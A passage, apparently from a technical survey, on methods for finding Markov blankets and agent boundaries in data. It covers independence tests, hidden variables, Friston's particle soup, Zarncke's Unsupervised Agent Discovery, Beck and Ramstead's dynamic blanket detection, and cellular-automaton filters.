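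$$\langle a - \text{proj}_C\,a,\; b - \text{proj}_C\,b \rangle = 0$$

This relation always satisfies composition. It satisfies intersection when the vectors are linearly independent, but Jiang and colleagues used 49,815 words, far more than the number of dimensions, so their vectors cannot be independent. Any d vectors in general position span a space of d dimensions, so the vectors of any d other words, whatever they mean, can be combined linearly to give the vector for "eggplant" exactly. Those d words form a minimal blanket. The exact definition therefore gives a huge number of blankets with no connection to meaning.

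Jiang and colleagues relaxed the condition by looking for a small set of words after whose removal the remainder of the target has an average similarity of zero with the remainders of all the other words. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.008 when their algorithm could choose from ten candidate words instead of one. The sets also seem to reflect meaning. For example, the set for "car" lay closer to the span of "road" and "vehicle" than to that of "sea" and "boat". But large positive and negative similarities can cancel to give an average of zero, so a relaxed blanket need not shield the target from any particular word. The experiments covered only the text vectors of CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, but the counting argument applies to any model that represents more things than it has dimensions.

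### Hidden variables

A blanket can also grow when the table leaves out a variable. Suppose ten genes stand in a row, and each shares one regulating protein with each of its neighbours. If the table includes the proteins, the first gene's blanket consists of its own regulators. Without them, the first gene depends on the second, so the second joins the blanket. The second gene is a collider between the proteins it shares with the first and third, so knowing it makes the first gene depend on the third. Knowing the third as well makes the first depend on the fourth, and so on until the blanket contains all nine other genes.

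Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*. The blanket keeps its usual members and gains every variable connected to the target or one of its children by a chain in which each neighbouring pair shares a hidden common cause. It also gains the parents of all those variables.

In practice, a detector will find only part of this larger blanket, and how far along the row that part extends will depend on the sample size. If each gene in the row is the sum of two regulators and a noise term, all with variance 1, the partial correlation between the first and second genes given the other eight is 0.36. It is −0.14 between the first and third, negative because, at a given level of the second gene, more of one of its regulators means less of the other. It is only 0.00015 between the first and tenth,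 and Fisher's Z test would need about 300 million samples for an even chance of detecting it.

### Selection bias

Li and colleagues also consider data that contain only some of the cases. In their example, a laboratory grows cells for many generations before measuring them, and fast-growing cells take over the dish. Suppose genes A and B both speed up growth. Cells with both genes off become rare, so a surviving cell with A off probably has B on. Each gene's state now helps predict the other's, and each enters the other's blanket, although neither affects the other. Growth is a collider, like the cough in the allergy example, but nearly every row of the table has the same value for growth.

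Li and colleagues proved that the minimal blanket remains unique under hidden variables and selection, provided that the data are faithful. A variable belongs to it exactly when it depends on the target given all the other measured variables. A search therefore needs only one test per variable, but each test conditions on all the others and so needs more samples than variables, which means Fisher's Z cannot run on 10,000 genes measured in 100 patients.

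Their algorithm, LoCaLS, then tries to identify the direct causes and effects in the blanket. It learns a small causal graph over the target and its blanket, keeps only the links and directions that provably agree with the full graph, and repeats this for other variables that might determine the remaining directions. On random graphs with up to 200 variables, 5 percent of them hidden and another 5 percent acting as selection variables, it matched or beat methods that learn the whole graph. With 200 variables, it used fewer than 1,000 tests, while most competitors used several thousand to tens of thousands.

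The simulated data in these tests suited the method because they were linear, had normally distributed noise and contained no cycles. Even so, its accuracy fell as the share of hidden variables rose from 5 to 20 percent. On real measurements of 33 plant genes, most of the links that LoCaLS found around two target genes fell within known chemical pathways, which is encouraging, although the true graph is unknown.

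### Feedback

The causal graphs defined so far have no loops, so they can't represent a case where price affects supply and supply affects price. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, extends blankets to graphs with loops by treating each loop as a unit. In the loop T → A → B → C → T, the usual recipe gives T a blanket of its parent C and its child A. Under the separation rule that Xiang uses, conditioning on one member of a loop does not block its influence on the next member. B therefore belongs to the blanket too, and so does any outside variable that affects A, B or C.

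That larger set can include more variables than necessary. If every relationship in the loop is linear and the noise terms are independent, A and C are enough to shield T from B. Xiang's results also assume a known graph, so they describe the blanket but don't provide a way to find it in data. If the measurements are time-stamped, a researcher can often remove the loop by treating each variable at each moment as a separate variable, so that price now affects supply next week. This works only if the measurements are more frequent than the feedback.

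### Small samples and near-failures

Shah and Peters prove that no conditional independence test works for every continuous distribution. Their proof hides something close to a copy of X in Z. Suppose that X and Y are dependent given a continuous measurement Z. If the digits of Z from the twentieth decimal place onwards are changed to encode the value of X, then Z determines X. Y then adds no information about X, so X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. No instrument could distinguish the altered data from the original. A test that raises a false alarm on at most 1 percent of the altered samples will therefore detect the real dependence in at most about 1 percent of the original ones.

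Practical tests avoid this problem by assuming that the relationships change smoothly with Z, so that patients aged 50.1 and 50.2 are comparable. This assumption is usually reasonable for age, but much less so for an encoded or compressed measurement. The problem does not arise when every variable has only a few possible values.

Defenders of faithfulness can also cite a theorem, which states that among all the probability distributions that fit a given graph, those that violate faithfulness have measure zero. Suppose that T affects B directly with strength c, and also through A, with strength a on the first step and b on the second. The total effect is c + ab, so T and B are independent only if c equals exactly −ab. If the strengths are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero.

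Near-cancellations are common, though. Suppose a, b and c are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and every variable has noise of variance 1. With 1,000 samples and a 1 percent threshold, Fisher's Z typically misses correlations below about 0.08, and the total effect falls within 0.08 of zero about 8 percent of the time. A network with 50 separate triangles of this kind has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one such near-cancellation. Lee and colleagues note that violations in finite samples can be quite common, and that the measure-zero results depend on somewhat arbitrary mathematical choices. The theorem establishes that enough data would eventually resolve nearly every randomly chosen network, but it doesn't guarantee that 1,000 rows are enough.

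### Physical and designed systems

Random parameters are also a poor model of engineered systems. The exact independences and redundancies that cause these failures have measure zero in a random network, but engineers build them in on purpose. A thermostat is designed to make the heater offset the heat lost through the walls. If it worked perfectly, the indoor temperature would be independent of the outdoor temperature, even though the cold air outside constantly affects the room. Some computer memory stores a parity bit, which records whether a group of data bits contains an odd number of ones, as in the three-coin example without the noise. Aircraft carry duplicate sensors, and databases keep backups.

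Physical laws have a similar effect because, as Boege points out, they can make one measured quantity an exact function of others, as when voltage equals current times resistance. Solid objects are an extreme case. If we attach ten markers to a robot's rigid forearm, with no three in a line, and track their positions exactly, any three markers fix the position of the whole forearm. Any three of the other nine markers therefore form a minimal blanket for the tenth, which gives it 84 minimal blankets. If the camera instead adds independent errors to each reading, the forearm's true position becomes a hidden common cause, and the minimal blanket contains all nine. In both cases the blanket consists of markers on the forearm itself, so it doesn't show where the forearm ends.

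## Grouping many variables into separate systems

A blanket algorithm needs a target, which in the forearm example was a single marker. Finding the forearm itself requires determining which markers belong together without a list of them. Even twenty variables can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways, so a practical method uses a shortcut to propose a few groups and then checks them.

### The blanket of a group

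Liu and Liu (2018) proved in a peer-reviewed paper, *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, that we can usually find a group's Markov blanket by taking the union of its members' blankets and removing the members themselves. This makes a proposed group easier to check. In the graph D → A → T → C ← S, the blanket of D is {A} and the blanket of A is {D, T}. Removing D and A from the union leaves {T}, and given T, the pair is independent of C and S.

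The proof requires a local version of the intersection property, so it fails when variables carry duplicate information. In Liu and Liu's counterexample, A and B each take the values 1, 2 and 3. Either both are 3 or neither is, and C depends only on which of these holds. Once B is known, A gives no further information about C, so A's blanket is {B}, and likewise B's blanket is {A}. The union of these blankets is empty once A and B are removed, but the pair carries 0.97 bits of information about C, so its correct blanket is {C}.

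The forearm has the same problem. With exact tracking, each forearm marker has a blanket made up of three other forearm markers. If we take the union of these blankets and remove the ten forearm markers, nothing is left, so the forearm appears to have no connection even to the upper arm.

Liu and Liu's algorithm starts from the union and finds the missing members with a grow phase and then a shrink phase. Treating the group as a single variable would avoid the problem in principle, but a group of ten two-valued variables would have 1,024 values. Under the five-sample rule, testing it against one other two-valued variable, with nothing else held fixed, needs 5,115 samples.

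### Reading a group off the couplings

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, also peer-reviewed, chose the group from a record of which parts of a system influence which. Karl Friston is a neuroscientist known for the free energy principle, which describes anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as if it were inferring what lies outside its blanket. He simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles, each with a position and a chemical state, that influence one another only at short range. After 2,048 simulated seconds he built a matrix A from the couplings of the last 256 seconds, with a 1 in row j and column i if particle i influenced particle j. From this he calculated a blanket matrix:

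$$B = A + A^T + A^T A$$

Multiplying B by a column of zeros and ones that marks a group gives nonzero entries for the group's children (from A), its parents (from the flipped matrix Aᵀ) and its children's parents (from AᵀA). If we mark only T in the five-variable graph, the nonzero entries are for T itself and the variables A, C and S, which form the blanket from before.

To choose the internal particles, Friston calculated the principal eigenvector of B, which scores each particle by how strongly it belongs to the most densely interconnected cluster. He labelled the eight highest-scoring particles internal and used B to find their blanket. He classed the blanket particles that external particles influence as sensory and the rest as active. The blanket had 38 particles, and the remaining 82 were external. The internal particles sat close together with the blanket around them. When Friston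 stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemical states, the structure fell apart.

The particles' layout is weak evidence that the method found a real object, because with short-range coupling, densely connected particles are bound to be neighbours and their blanket is bound to surround them. Friston also chose the number eight, so the method returns eight internal particles whether or not the soup contains a distinct object. The collapse is more informative because the selection procedure doesn't guarantee it, though any densely connected region might collapse in the same way.

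Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to brain imaging in *Parcels and particles*. They estimated the couplings from the data, grouped brain areas into blanketed parcels, then treated a summary of each parcel's blanket as new variables and repeated the grouping at larger scales. They had intended this as a practical way to simplify brain scans, but wrote that the theory, including whether the partition is unique, had proved too involved for a simple procedure. They offered the work as a case study instead.

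A more basic difficulty is that two variables with no direct coupling can still be dependent given everything that lies between them. Suppose that b drives both x and y, which do not affect each other:

$$\dot b = -b + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot x = b - x + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot y = b - y + \text{noise}$$

If the three noise terms are independent and equally strong, the partial correlation between x and y given the current value of b is 0.2, because earlier values of b affected both x and y and the current value only partly reflects those earlier values. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two standard models of out-of-equilibrium systems to question whether missing couplings imply a Markov blanket.

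According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), a Markov blanket exists whenever external variables influence only sensory ones, internal variables influence only active ones, and the circulating part of the motion obeys certain restrictions. For jointly normal data, a blanket exists exactly when every entry of the inverse covariance matrix that links an internal variable to an external one is zero, according to *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021).

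### Causal blankets

Testing for a blanket using only present values rules out systems with ordinary memory, even when the test is done correctly. A squirrel that buried a nut yesterday has information in its brain about where the nut is, even though nothing it now senses or does may reveal the location. This would be impossible if the squirrel had a blanket made of present sensory and active variables, because the inside could then share no more information with the outside than with the blanket. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed workshop paper, makes this objection and defines inputs and outputs by their effect on the future.

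They start with a system already split into two parts, X and Y. Two past histories of X count as equivalent if they always give the same prediction for Y's next state:

$$x \equiv x' \;\text{ when }\; p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y) = p(y_{t+1} \mid x', y) \;\text{ for every past } y \text{ and next state } y_{t+1}$$

The active variable records only which class X's history falls into, where histories are grouped by their effect on Y's next state. The sensory variable does the same for Y's history and its effect on X's next state. Suppose X is a thermostat set to 20 degrees and Y is the room. The thermostat's display does not affect the room, so the active variable reduces to whether the heating is on. Temperatures of 15 and 17 degrees both switch the heating on, so they count as the same sensory input.

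Rosas and colleagues proved that every two-part system has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling, even if its statistics change over time, so even a pointless split has one. To tell good splits from bad ones, they measure how much information the two parts' next states share when both pasts are known. The blanket can't account for this information. For example, if X and Y both copy the same new flip of a hidden coin at every step, neither past predicts anything, so the causal blanket is empty, but X and Y still share one bit per step.

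A low remainder doesn't show that a split is good either. If each variable's update depends only on the previous step and its own independent noise, the remainder is zero for every possible split, including one through the middle of the thermostat. The measure can therefore rule out some splits but often can't distinguish between the others. The paper gives proofs and a theoretical example but doesn't apply the method to measured data.

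### Cutting a graph at its weakest point

In an unreviewed note, *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, Hallgren proposes a way to split variables into two groups. Each variable is a node, and the link between each pair is weighted by their mutual information. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm then finds the minimum cut, the division for which the links it cuts have the smallest total weight. It does this quickly, without checking every division.

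The note's example is a cell with three internal variables, two in the membrane and three outside. According to its table of mutual information, a cut between the membrane and the outside severs links totalling 2.0 bits, and a cut between the interior and the membrane severs 2.4 bits. The note gives 1.8 and 2.2 because it leaves out some small links. The algorithm therefore chooses the first cut, and Hallgren identifies the two membrane variables as the blanket. But all three outside variables also have links across that cut, so calling the membrane the blanket requires knowing which side is the inside.

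Finding a minimum cut and finding a Markov blanket are different problems, contrary to Hallgren's claim, because the cut uses only pairs of variables and never holds other variables fixed. In the parity example, every pair has zero mutual information, so a cut between Y and the three coins that determine it has zero weight. Minimum cuts also tend to split off single variables with few links. In the five-variable graph, the minimum cut has a weight of 0.31 bits and separates S from the other four. The method could still be a fast way to propose groups to check with a proper independence test.

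### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Gunnar Zarncke, who runs the German AI alignment nonprofit aintelope, combined clustering with such a test. He published Unsupervised Agent Discovery in December 2025 as a blog post with code, not as a reviewed paper. It takes unlabelled recordings of many variables over time and looks for agents as follows:

1. Discard variables that show too little activity.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, using the mutual information between them.
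3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing leakage up to a threshold ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Label each cluster's variables as internal, sensory or active, and everything else as external.

The leakage is the information that the next internal and external states share once the cluster's present state is known:

$$I(I_{t+1};\, E_{t+1} \mid I_t, S_t, A_t) \le \varepsilon$$

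Suppose a controller has one memory bit, which copies the sensor's last reading 90 percent of the time. The other 10 percent of the time, interference sets the bit to the current position of an external switch, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently at each step. If the last reading was 1, the memory bit is certain to be 1 when the switch is at 1 and has a 90 percent chance of being 1 when the switch is at 0. Our uncertainty about the memory bit is then 0.286 bits if we don't know the switch's position and 0.234 bits on average if we do. The leakage is the difference, 0.052 bits, and by symmetry it is the same when the last reading was 0. The controller therefore counts as a separate system if the leakage threshold is 0.1 bits, but not if it is 0.01.

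Limited data can produce a similar number even when there is no leak. With 1,000 time steps and six two-valued variables held fixed, chance alone makes the measured leakage average about 0.046 bits. With 10,000 steps the average falls to about 0.005 bits, so a sensible threshold depends on both the system and the length of the recording.

Some leakage should be tolerated because real systems receive influences that bypass every measured input, such as heat or vibration. Zarncke argues instead that some leakage is necessary because an agent that leaked nothing couldn't learn from its environment. This seems mistaken, because whatever arrives through the sensory variables doesn't count as leakage.

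Zarncke tested the method on simulated agents, each a simple state machine, in a shared environment. When the agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the algorithm quickly merged them into one. He considers this reasonable, since they were not causally independent. But the retry rule also pushes towards merging, because every failed test leads to fewer, larger clusters. The limit is a single cluster containing every variable, which passes automatically because there is nothing outside it to leak to.

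The method also merged identical agents into one. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels that stand apart but respond to sunlight in exactly the same way. Their readings predict one another perfectly, so the clustering step groups them, and the combined cluster passes the blanket test. An owner who wants to count the panels would consider this a failure, although the panels differ in the data only by their labels.

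The third problem was that the algorithm tended to put variables that rarely change in the wrong group unless it had many samples. Zarncke modified the simulated agents so that their states changed more often. This made the test easier but didn't solve the problem for real systems, where an emergency shut-off might operate once in ten years.

Zarncke says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data. It slows down sharply as the number of variables grows, a hidden common cause can mislead it, and it assumes that the system stays the same throughout the recording. Related work on changing systems is also at an early stage. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses Markov blankets to divide a recording into periods with different causal structures, but its experiments covered only linear relationships and two or three kinds of period. The Foresight Institute's 2026 project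 page, *Gunnar Zarncke*, lists Unsupervised Agent Discovery as a current project. One of the project's aims is to let regulators detect agents without relying on what their designers say.

### The objection that blankets are everywhere

Every group of variables has a blanket, even if that blanket is just all the variables outside the group. Friston's soup contains about 1.4 trillion possible groups of eight particles, and each has a blanket. Checking whether a group has a blanket therefore can't tell us whether it is a cell or half a cell plus a drop of water.

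Proponents of the free energy principle accept much of this. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) states that the Markov blanket "is not special" and that some of the more interesting boundaries are not strictly Markov blankets. In *Markov blankets in the brain*, Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020) find blankets around single neurons, columns of neurons and whole networks, and argue that no scale is privileged. Even for a single neuron, the blanket in their model consists of voltages, not the cell's physical edge.

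One reply is to require the blanket to last. Friston says that a candle flame has no blanket because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. This excludes some systems, but if the blanket has to consist of the same molecules throughout, the requirement may also exclude living bodies, which replace their molecules.

Other proposals rank the candidate blankets. Friston conjectures that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, those whose states vary least, but he points out that a petrified stone's blanket would also have low entropy. Possati's preprint *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a degree of separation between 0 and 1 at each point in space. This describes weak boundaries better, but someone still has to decide how much separation is enough for something to count as a separate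 thing.

An unsigned working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), proposes choosing a scale of description before looking for boundaries. The chosen scale is the one at which the present state, drawn uniformly at random, gives the most information about the next. Suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three is equally likely to lead to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. The present state then gives 0.81 bits about the next. Merging the first three states into one raises this to 1 bit, so the coarser description is chosen. The draft argues that, in systems shaped by selection, the boundaries found at the chosen scale will be those of agents, but it reports no experiments.

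A simpler ranking compares the size of a group's blanket with the size of the group. On a large grid where each variable interacts only with its four neighbours, a square block of 100 variables has a blanket of 40, while 100 widely scattered variables have a blanket of 400. This rules out most arbitrary groups. But if all the interactions are equally strong, every square block of that size scores the same wherever it is, and the grid contains no separate objects. The ranking can only pick out an object if the interactions inside it differ from those across its edge.

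## Following a boundary that moves

The methods in the previous section put each variable in one group for the whole recording. This works for a brain area, but not for a flame, which is always burning new fuel, or for an animal that walks away. If the variables describe places, the set that belongs to the animal changes whenever it moves, and if they describe particles, the set changes whenever the animal eats or breathes.

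### The grasshopper argument

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski turned this into an argument against using Markov blankets as boundaries, crediting the idea to Sam Eisenstat. The argument uses a causal graph whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular moments. An animal that sits still or moves along a predictable path occupies a known set of these variables, and we can draw a blanket around them. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. If the set of variables includes both landing places, it always includes some empty air, and if it includes neither, it leaves out the grasshopper after the jump.

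Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, not of one outcome. If we knew the value of every variable, there would be nothing left to learn, so every set would trivially be a blanket. Demski considered a graph with a single node for "the grasshopper at this moment", wherever it is, but drawing that graph requires having already found the grasshopper.

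John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, including a variable calculated from many others, and need not be a set of nodes in the graph. Suppose that a grasshopper is equally likely to be in the left or right half of a garden, that each half is lit or dark with equal probability, and that the grasshopper's eye registers the light in its half. The light on the left provides only 0.19 bits of information about the eye. A blanket made of measured variables has to include both lights and the grasshopper's position. But a single calculated variable, the light at the grasshopper's position, makes the eye independent of everything else.

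Demski accepted this and marked the post as no longer endorsed, but he and Wentworth both still thought something was missing. Wentworth said the simplest setup doesn't account for where the agent is. Demski reported that Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied, because a variable calculated from many others may have no clear place in the causal graph. Critch's boundaries depend on telling inputs from outputs, and that distinction could then be lost. Another participant suggested preserving it with a coarser causal graph in which interventions correspond to interventions in the detailed one.

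Zarncke accepts the point about moving agents and proposes looking for invariants, quantities that stay the same as the agent moves. His program does not look for them yet.

Jeff Beck objected in the same discussion that the definition does not require a blanket to stay in one place. Since blankets are everywhere, he added, the statistics of a blanket over time define an object. He also claimed that the overlap of several variables' blankets is always a blanket. Another commenter disproved this with a three-by-three grid whose arrows point right and down. The blankets of the two top corners share only the variable between them, which does not separate any of the other eight from the rest.

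### Labels that change over time

Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's dynamic Markov blanket detection algorithm (2025) infers the boundary's location from the data, along with the other unknowns. Its input is a set of measurements of many small elements, which can be particles or fixed places, at every time step. It labels each element at each step as object, boundary or environment.

With 200 places along a fuse, there are about 10^95 ways to label a single moment. Beck and Ramstead avoid searching through them by assuming that a few hidden variables drive all the measurements. These come in three blocks: s summarises the environment, b the boundary and z the inside of the object. Each block's next value is a weighted sum of present values, plus a constant c and some noise:

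$$\begin{pmatrix} s_{t+1}\\ b_{t+1}\\ z_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0\\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz}\\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} s_t\\ b_t\\ z_t\end{pmatrix} + c + \text{noise}$$

The two zeros mean that the environment and the inside affect each other only through b. If the noise terms are independent, the leakage that Zarncke measures is exactly zero for these hidden variables. However, the present value of b is not necessarily a full Markov blanket, because s and z can still be correlated through earlier values of b, like x and y in the previous section.

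The second equation governs the labels. If ω_i,t is the label of element i at time t, the probability of moving from label j to label k is a fixed number:

$$P(\omega_{i,t+1} = k \mid \omega_{i,t} = j) = M_{jk}$$

The algorithm learns these numbers from the data, except that it sets the probability of jumping between environment and object to zero in both directions. The table might look like this:

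| Label now | Environment next | Boundary next | Object next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Boundary | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Object | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

As a flame passes, a place on the fuse therefore goes from environment to boundary to object, then back through boundary to environment. If the time steps are so far apart that the flame front crosses a place between two of them, the rule forces at least one wrong label.

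The third equation connects the hidden variables to the measurements y of each element:

$$y_{i,t} = C_{\omega_{i,t}} \begin{pmatrix} s_t\\ b_t\\ z_t\end{pmatrix} + d_{\omega_{i,t}} + \text{noise}$$

Here C is a matrix of weights and d a constant, and both depend on the element's label. For an element with the object label, C has zeros for s and b, so the element's measurements depend only on z. Measurements of boundary elements depend only on b, and those of environment elements only on s. Each label can have several versions, called roles, each with its own C and d. For example, burned and unburned fuse both belong to the environment but have very different fuel levels.

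To find several objects at once, the model gives each object its own b and z. The objects can then influence one another only through their boundaries and the shared environment.

The algorithm starts with a guess and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each label for each element at each moment, holding the hidden variables and parameters at their current estimates.
2. Estimate the path of the hidden variables, given those label probabilities.
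3. Re-estimate the parameters, meaning the matrices, the constants and the noise levels.

Given the hidden variables, the algorithm can compute each element's labels separately, so the number of label calculations grows in proportion to the number of elements. The documentation of *pyDMBD*, the program that implements the method, identifies the matrix inversions in step 2 as the main bottleneck and therefore recommends keeping the number of hidden variables small.

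This algorithm assumes that, among the hidden variables, the boundary shields the inside from the outside, and it searches for the labels that best fit the data under that assumption. Unlike the algorithms that find the blanket of a single variable, it never tests whether measured variables are independent.

### Choosing the simplest description

Because blankets are everywhere, Beck and Ramstead need a rule for choosing among them. They argue that requiring a blanket to keep the same elements is too strict, because it excludes flames, and too loose, because it admits any connected stretch of the fuse, whether or not it is burning. They instead prefer the labels that give the most compact description of the whole system's behaviour.

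The algorithm's score puts this into practice. The score is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\text{data} \mid \text{hidden variables, labels, parameters})] - KL(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term increases as the model fits the data better. In the second, q is what the algorithm has inferred about the hidden variables, labels and parameters, p is what it assumed about them beforehand, and KL measures the difference between q and p. An extra hidden variable adds to this penalty, so it raises the score only if it improves the fit by more. If two balls always swing together, one hidden variable can describe both. Giving them different labels would mean describing the same motion twice, so the score is higher when they share a label.

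Beck and Ramstead give "proton" as an example of a useful label. Calling a collection of smaller particles a proton lets a physicist predict its charge and mass without tracking its parts. Beck and Ramstead don't claim that the labels have any significance beyond this.

This largely answers an objection by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, who argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that anyone who uses blankets to pick out real things relies mostly on extra premises. Beck and Ramstead openly add such a premise. But the blanket then matters less than the term suggests, since every labelling the algorithm considers has a blanket structure and the algorithm chooses between them by score. The result also depends on how the algorithm measures simplicity. It uses linear equations and normally distributed noise, so a different family of models could give a different boundary for the same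 recording.

### Four experiments

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulations. They ran it at least ten times on each, with 50 passes through the data per run, and reported the run with the highest score.

In Newton's cradle, five balls hang in a row, and when one swings in from one side, one flies out on the other. The simulations started with zero, one, two or three displaced balls. A static method found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The method works from the forces between the balls, as Friston's soup method works from couplings.

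The dynamic algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. It labelled balls as the boundary when they briefly picked up speed in a collision, so most of the time no ball had that label. In the next most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, the moving balls on one side were the object, and those on the other side were the environment. Balls that moved together always shared a label.

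Beck and Ramstead say that these solutions match the two ways people usually see the toy, as a pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. This is plausible but rests on their own impression. In the more common solution, the object is the motion itself, which passes from the balls on one side to those on the other, rather than any particular set of balls.

The simulated burning fuse was a line of fuel particles with heat, fuel and oxygen at each point. The algorithm received 200 recordings, each covering 200 places and 800 time steps. Fuel and oxygen supplies varied, so some flames flickered and others went out. The algorithm labelled the burning region as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the environment. When one flame went out, the object label disappeared. The model used only about six of its 12 available hidden variables and about seven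 of its 12 available roles.

The burning fuse example is the best evidence for the simplicity rule. Some runs ended with less sensible labels, such as calling the burned part of the fuse the object, but the sensible solution had the highest score. Unexpectedly, the hidden variable for the inside of the flame tracked how much heat the flame was releasing, while the environment's variable tracked where the flame was. To follow the flame, an observer would have to read the environment's variable.

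**The Lorenz attractor.** The Lorenz equations describe a point that circles one of two loops in space and switches between them at irregular intervals. The algorithm labelled the point as object on the left loop, environment on the right loop and boundary during the switches. Because the point was the only element, the other two labels applied to nothing at any given moment. The algorithm had divided the recording into periods, which can be useful, but it hadn't separated an object from its surroundings. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as a single object that switches between two phases.

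The last simulation used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life system in which particles attract or repel one another depending on distance. The particles started out disordered and formed a simulated cell, with a nucleus surrounded by a membrane. Later the membrane grew rotating, tail-like structures and the nucleus tightened. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five: the initial disorder, the simple membrane, the complex membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus.

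The algorithm counted the membrane as a new object when it grew its tails, and the nucleus as a new object when it tightened, so these five objects are not five parts of a cell. This fits Beck and Ramstead's definition, in which an object's type depends on how its boundary behaves, but a biologist would say that the same cell was there throughout. The algorithm can follow a boundary as it moves and as its matter changes, but it may lose track when the object starts to behave differently. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept changing labels as the nucleus pulsed.

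### How far the results go

All four systems are small simulations, and Beck and Ramstead judged the labels by whether they looked right, without F1 scores or comparisons with labels fixed in advance. Picking the highest-scoring run is reasonable for an algorithm that can get stuck on a poor answer, and better than picking the run that looks best. But they describe solutions as more or less common without giving counts, so a user can't tell how many runs a new problem would need. Some settings also depended on judgment. The *pyDMBD* documentation recommends several roles per label because the results are "more sensible", especially for travelling waves.

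Labels can look right even when the model of the underlying causes is poor. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* divides simulated recordings into periods whose true boundaries are known. With 15 variables and 2,000 time steps, its best method assigned 99.93 percent of the time steps to the correct period, but its F1 for recovering the causal links within each period was only 0.49. Scoring Beck and Ramstead's simulations the same way might have shown that their plausible labels came with equally doubtful equations.

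They say the present version can't be relied on for prediction, for two reasons. The hidden variables follow linear equations, so the algorithm treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. And the probability of changing labels doesn't depend on what the boundary is doing, although the general version of their model allows it to. Without new data, the label probabilities therefore drift towards those of a random guess. With the numbers in the table above, an element that certainly belongs to the object has a 39 percent chance of having the object label 20 steps later, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three labels. So the algorithm can mark where a boundary was in a recording, but it isn't reliable enough for a robot that has to predict the boundary's position to keep clear of the object.

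Beck and Ramstead planned to address both problems with models that switch between several sets of linear equations. *pyDMBD* also includes scripts for Friston's soup and for a flock of birds that splits up. The flock would be a good test of whether one object can become two in the model.

Independent tests appear to be scarce. The most direct follow-up, Possati's *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), adds a designer's requirements to the score, such as a comfortable outside temperature for a cup. Its simulated cups consist of 30 points along the wall, each with seven measurements. In one experiment, Possati made the points almost identical, so the data contained no information about where a boundary should be. The algorithm still returned a boundary of six points for an espresso cup's requirements and three for a travel mug's, in all five runs for each.

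The algorithm returned consistent boundaries that came entirely from the requirements. This may be useful to a designer, who aims to choose a surface, but it is a warning to anyone trying to detect one. Possati describes the experiments as an illustration of the theory's internal consistency, not an empirical validation. The experiments also provide little evidence about moving boundaries, because his simplified program labels each point by its average measurements over time, which discards the motion that Beck and Ramstead's algorithm uses.

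## Finding individuals in cellular automata and artificial life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update together by the same rule, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. In the Game of Life, the best-known example, every cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which cycles through four shapes and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. After 12 steps it has left the three-by-three box it started in.

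The rule refers only to single cells and their neighbours, so a method that finds gliders has to infer them from the grid's behaviour. The experimenter knows the rule exactly, can rerun any history and can change any cell, but the automaton doesn't define where a glider ends. A glider's five live cells always fit in a three-by-three box, but in two of its four shapes a dead cell just outside the box comes alive on the next step.

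### Filters that mark unusual cells

Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, built two filters that can find objects without a description of them in advance. The researchers first tested the filters on elementary automata. These consist of a single row of two-state cells, and each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Stacking the successive rows gives a picture of the automaton's history. Under rule 110, for example, small irregular particles travel through a regular background.

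The first filter only observes. For each cell at each step, it takes the earlier cells that could have influenced it (the past light cone) and the later cells that it could influence (the future light cone). Two pasts belong to the same local causal state if they give the same probabilities for the future, much as the causal blankets of Rosas and colleagues group histories by their effects. The local complexity of a cell at position r and time t depends on how common its causal state s is:

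$$C(r,t) = -\log_2 \Pr(s(r,t))$$

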